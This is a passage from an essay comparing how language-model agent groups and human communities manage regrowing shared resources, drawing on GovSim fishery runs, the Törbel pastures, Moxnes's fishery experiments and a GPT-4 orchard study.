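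But the voters' approval was 50 percentage points higher when the ballot described the smallest lake than when it described the stable one. Agents can evidently use the limit when told it, much as the universalization hint helped agents that hadn't worked out the limit themselves. In the game, they had to infer the shortage from a changing lake, and the Flash law, which left no fish to breed, suggests that some of them couldn't.

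Qwen 3.5 122B is the clearest case of a group rejecting a remedy that one of its members was willing to use. Without extended reasoning, no group of these agents avoided starvation in the smallest lake when all five voted on laws. When one agent could enact laws alone, four of five groups did. Removing the vote solved only part of the problem, because these groups ended with 1.8 agents on average. They lost about three members, while a full lake required the loss of only one.

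A vote in favor isn't good evidence of understanding either, because approval of the delayed removal was only somewhat lower where the lake could feed everyone than where it couldn't. It was 49% in the stable lake, 60% in the one that fell to 65 tons and 55% in the smallest.

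## How human groups handle the same problem

Some communities have sustained a pasture or forest for centuries with rules suited to local conditions, though few of those rules involve a calculation. In laboratory experiments, people who harvest a regrowing resource for the first time often deplete it, much as the agents do.

### Winter hay and summer grass

The farmers of Törbel, a village in the Swiss canton of Valais, share high summer pastures. Written rules going back to 1483 keep outsiders' animals off this land, limit how many animals each member may graze there and require members to contribute labor every year. A regulation of 1517 forbids anyone to send up more cows than they can feed through the winter.

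In *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common* (1976), the anthropologist Robert Netting compared common and private property in the village of Törbel. Pasture, forest, water and paths were held in common, while meadows, fields and buildings belonged to individuals. Winter hay came from the meadows, so each household's private land determined how much of the common land it could use. Ostrom later included Törbel as a case in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

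Suppose the village's hay normally lasts 60 cows through the winter. After a dry summer there is enough for only 45, so no more than 45 cows go up to pasture the following year. The limit drops by a quarter without anyone estimating how fast grass grows. The haystack is in effect a measurement of that growth, because hay is a season's grass that a farmer can see and weigh. This makes the rule better than "take half of what is there", which adjusts to the stock but ignores the growth rate.

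The rule also removes much of the incentive to add animals in Hardin's example. A herder can't buy an extra cow in spring, fatten it on everyone's grass and sell it in autumn. Each additional animal needs a winter's hay, which its owner alone must provide.

The rule adjusts the limit by the right amount if the village's meadows produce enough hay for about as many cows as its summer pasture can feed. If farmers cleared forest for new meadows or bought hay from the valley, the rule would allow more cows even though the high pasture hadn't improved. The limit also lags by a year because last summer's hay determines the size of this summer's herd.

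Törbel's water rule needed even less arithmetic. According to House of Switzerland's *The Swiss village that changed ecology*, villagers could begin using water when the first sunlight hit the Weisshorn, a nearby peak. Few people could read or write at the time, but anyone could see whether the peak was lit. Such rules seem typical. *Introducing Ecological Dynamics into Common-Pool Resource Experiments* (2010) notes that long-lasting arrangements regulate where, when and how people harvest rather than how much. GovSim's fishers choose only how many tons to catch, so they couldn't apply most of these rules.

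Conditions in Törbel were also favorable. Swissinfo describes the village Netting studied as fairly homogeneous, with no resident aristocracy and no recognizable group of landless workers. Other Swiss communities that tied summer grazing to winter feed gave residents without full rights little or no access to the common land, so a rule that suits the pasture can still harm the people it excludes.

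### Overuse without a rival

The Norwegian researcher Erling Moxnes tested whether people overuse a resource even when they have it to themselves. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each managed a separate simulation of the same fish stock. The stock was unfished at the start, and each manager had exclusive rights to it, so competition could not explain any overfishing.

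On average, the managers still built 60% too much fleet capacity, and the fish stock ended up 15% below its best level. Moxnes thinks the likely cause is "misperception of feedback", meaning that people misjudge how their own actions change the resource over time.

This could happen, for example, in the logistic lake with r = 1, where the best first catch is twice as large as each later one. An owner who buys enough boats for the first month will have twice as many as the later catches require.

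The managers did more damage to the budget than to the fish. In the simple logistic model, where the best level is half of carrying capacity, a stock 15% below that level still grows about 98% as fast. Moxnes compares the experiment's overcapacity and tough quotas to those in real fisheries, which suggests that the managers noticed the problem and cut back after they had bought the boats.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* (1996), Moxnes asked people to set reindeer quotas for a district where overgrazing had badly depleted the lichen the animals eat. Every participant erred toward overuse. Moxnes attributes this to their viewing the resource as static and using poor rules of thumb.

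A hypothetical district shows why it is dangerous to rely on a static picture of the lichen. The district can hold 100 units of lichen, which regrows logistically at r = 0.2 a year. With 50 units present, the lichen grows by 5 a year, enough to support a herd that eats 4. With only 20 units, it grows by 3.2, so the same herd eats into the stock. The loss is 0.8 units in the first year, but less lichen means less growth, and the lichen runs out in the twelfth year. Cutting the herd's consumption to 3.2 while 20 units remain would hold the stock at that level, and cutting it to 1 would let the lichen recover to 50 in about ten years.

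Four DeepSeek-V3 agents made a similar mistake when they kept using the quota for a full lake after the stock had fallen. The people managing the lichen may also have been thinking of a healthy pasture.

### Tokens that grow back

Janssen, Holahan, Ostrom and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, had groups of five people harvest a resource that regrew as they collected it. The players moved around a 29-by-29 grid on a screen, collecting tokens worth two cents each. Each four-minute period started with 210 tokens, and how fast new tokens appeared depended on how many were left nearby.

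A group that collected everything at once would get little more than the original 210, while one that kept the grid half full and collected the rest just before time ran out could expect about 665.

The experiment involved 165 people in 33 groups, and each group played six periods. In either the first three or the last three, players could chat by text before each period, punish each other during play, or do both. A player who punished another lost one token, and the target lost two.

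Without either option, groups new to the game emptied the grid in about 90 seconds. They emptied it even faster in the second and third periods, perhaps because each player had learned that the others would not wait.

The paper's regression implies the following harvests per group and period:

| Situation | First period | Third period |
|---|---|---|
| New players, no talk or punishment | 289 tokens | 269 tokens |
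| Punishment only, after three periods with neither | 289 tokens | 263 tokens |
| Talk only, after three periods with neither | 407 tokens | 442 tokens |
| Neither, after three periods of talk | 410 tokens | 391 tokens |

Any tokens beyond the first 210 grew during the period. The new players therefore harvested about 80 tokens of regrowth in their first period, and groups that could talk harvested about 230 by their third. The best strategy yields about 455 tokens of regrowth, so even the groups that could talk harvested only about half of what was possible.

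Many of the groups that could chat agreed not to harvest for a set time so that the tokens could multiply. Like Törbel's rule about sunlight, this is a rule about when to harvest. Groups could also adjust it, waiting longer in the next period if they had waited too briefly. Their harvests rose by about 17 tokens each time, and they kept most of the gain after the experimenters removed the chat.

Punishment on its own didn't help. Janssen and colleagues argue that a player who loses two tokens without explanation can't tell whether the offense was going too fast, taking too much or harvesting in the wrong place. Punished players slowed down if the group had been able to talk, but behaved like everyone else if it hadn't. Groups that had used punishment alongside talk did worse once they lost both, which suggests the penalties had weakened their agreements.

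Talk made much less difference to survival in GovSim's fishery, where the prompt states how fast the fish regrow. On the grid, regrowth depends on where the remaining tokens are, so players gain more from comparing what they have seen.

### People and GPT-4 in the same orchard

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language model agents in Commons Harvest, a game from Google DeepMind's Melting Pot suite. Players collect apples from six trees. Apples grow back faster on a tree with more apples left, and if someone takes a tree's last apple, the tree disappears for good.

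*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024), an earlier study of the same game with three language model agents, describes good play as leaving the last apple on every tree and attacking players who don't. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues added one such player to every group, a bot that harvested without restraint. They also removed apples at random one, two or three times per episode. Each time, every apple on a tree with more than one apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being removed. Every group played all nine combinations of frequency and probability in order of difficulty.

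All the agents ran on GPT-4. The main text doesn't give the number of human participants, so it is hard to judge how much the human results depend on a few skilled groups.

The resilience score combines the number of apples left, the number of trees left, how equally players shared the harvest and how long they waited between apples. Each measure is scored against an undisturbed baseline episode, and a score of 1 means the disruption made no difference. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, so one low score reduces it sharply. For example, three measures at 1 and one at 0.25 have a harmonic mean of 0.57 and an ordinary average of 0.81.

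| Group | Resilience over the nine scenarios |
|---|---|
| People, with talk | High throughout, and the highest of the four |
| People, without talk | High throughout, slightly lower |
| GPT-4 agents, with talk | High in several intermediate scenarios, low in the most severe |
| GPT-4 agents, without talk | Falls sharply as the disruptions increase |

The agents tended to exhaust every tree by the end of an episode. People took apples about as often but left more apples and trees. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think this is probably because people spared the last apple.

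People then played a harder version that was four times as long and had slower regrowth. Groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios. The agents didn't play this version, because their orchards had collapsed even in the shorter one. People didn't fully preserve their orchards either, as only about 60% of the trees and 25% of the apples remained.

The scores probably exaggerate the difference in resilience. All four groups share one baseline, which lies between the typical results of people and agents without disruptions. If people usually keep 40 apples and agents keep 20, for example, the baseline is 30. After a shock that removes a quarter of each group's apples, people have 30 and score 1 against the baseline, while agents have 15 and score 0.5. Both withstood the shock equally well, but the agents score lower because they started with fewer apples.

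People and agents also didn't play quite the same game. People watched the screen and steered with a keyboard, while the agents read a summary that a program wrote from a text map of their surroundings. An agent could therefore lose a tree for a reason unrelated to norms, because its summary was unclear about which apple was the last. People spoke in ten-second voice messages, and agents wrote up to 50 words at each step. After every scenario, the agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and stored the lessons.

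GPT-4 is also a weak representative of current agents, since most newer models manage GovSim's fishery far better than it did. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people still outperform current agents.

The experimenters told human participants that a tree without apples never recovers. The rule "leave the last apple" follows directly from that. It keeps a tree alive whether apples return quickly or slowly, so players could use the same rule in the harder version. Their success therefore doesn't show that they had fitted a norm to the regrowth rate. Proposals and agreements made up only a small share of the messages in both populations. People may have managed the orchard well mainly because each of them understood one instruction and acted on it.

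### Copying the advice without the corrections

A language model could repeat many rules from human writing about commons, but the one from Törbel would not help an agent at GovSim's lake, which has no winter or hay. The rule fits Törbel because of the village's meadows and the cows in its barns, and because people who lived off the pasture for generations could see how their rules affected it. A model can learn to repeat the rule, or the general advice to protect the grass, without learning how to find a similar measure for another resource.

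A more precise version of the recitation view is that agents may have learned the language people use to justify their limits without learning the habit of checking those limits against results and changing them. Kate's proposal of a 40-ton cap is an example.

However, agents can make such corrections. The gradual cuts in fishing effort in Gupta and colleagues' village look similar to what the groups that talked learned to do on Janssen and colleagues' grid. The GPT-4 agents in the orchard didn't seem to benefit from keeping memories between episodes, but each scenario was harder than the one before, which would have hidden a small improvement.

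GovSim's agents have no earlier generations to learn from, so laboratory groups are a fairer comparison for them than Törbel. Their closest human counterparts are the strangers who cleared a grid of tokens in 90 seconds. Motives affect how people harvest as well. In *The emergence of cooperation from shared goals in the Systemic Sustainability Game* (2021), online groups with common goals sustained their resource, while individualistic groups depleted it.

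Some of the agents' failures look like Moxnes's results. In Tuoti's *MASTOC-LLM* (2026), three language model agents keep cows on a shared pasture. Early runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1 produced four recurring kinds of collapse, one of which Tuoti calls "Overshoot-Panic". The name would also describe the behavior of Moxnes's fishery managers, who bought too many boats and then imposed tough quotas.

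This resemblance doesn't settle whether agents copy people. A model could learn human misjudgments from the human text it was trained on, but a resource that responds slowly and unevenly can also mislead anyone who reasons from its present state. Moxnes's participants could make the same mistake without imitating each other.

People can also keep a stock alive without harvesting it efficiently. *Avoiding catastrophic collapse in small-scale fisheries through inefficient cooperation* (2023) describes a game for small-scale fishers in Thailand in which overfishing could cause a sudden, lasting fall in the stock's growth rate. As the title indicates, cooperation prevented the collapse but was inefficient. These fishers could prevent the fall by fishing less, whereas the lakes in Rehm's simulation shrank whatever the agents did.
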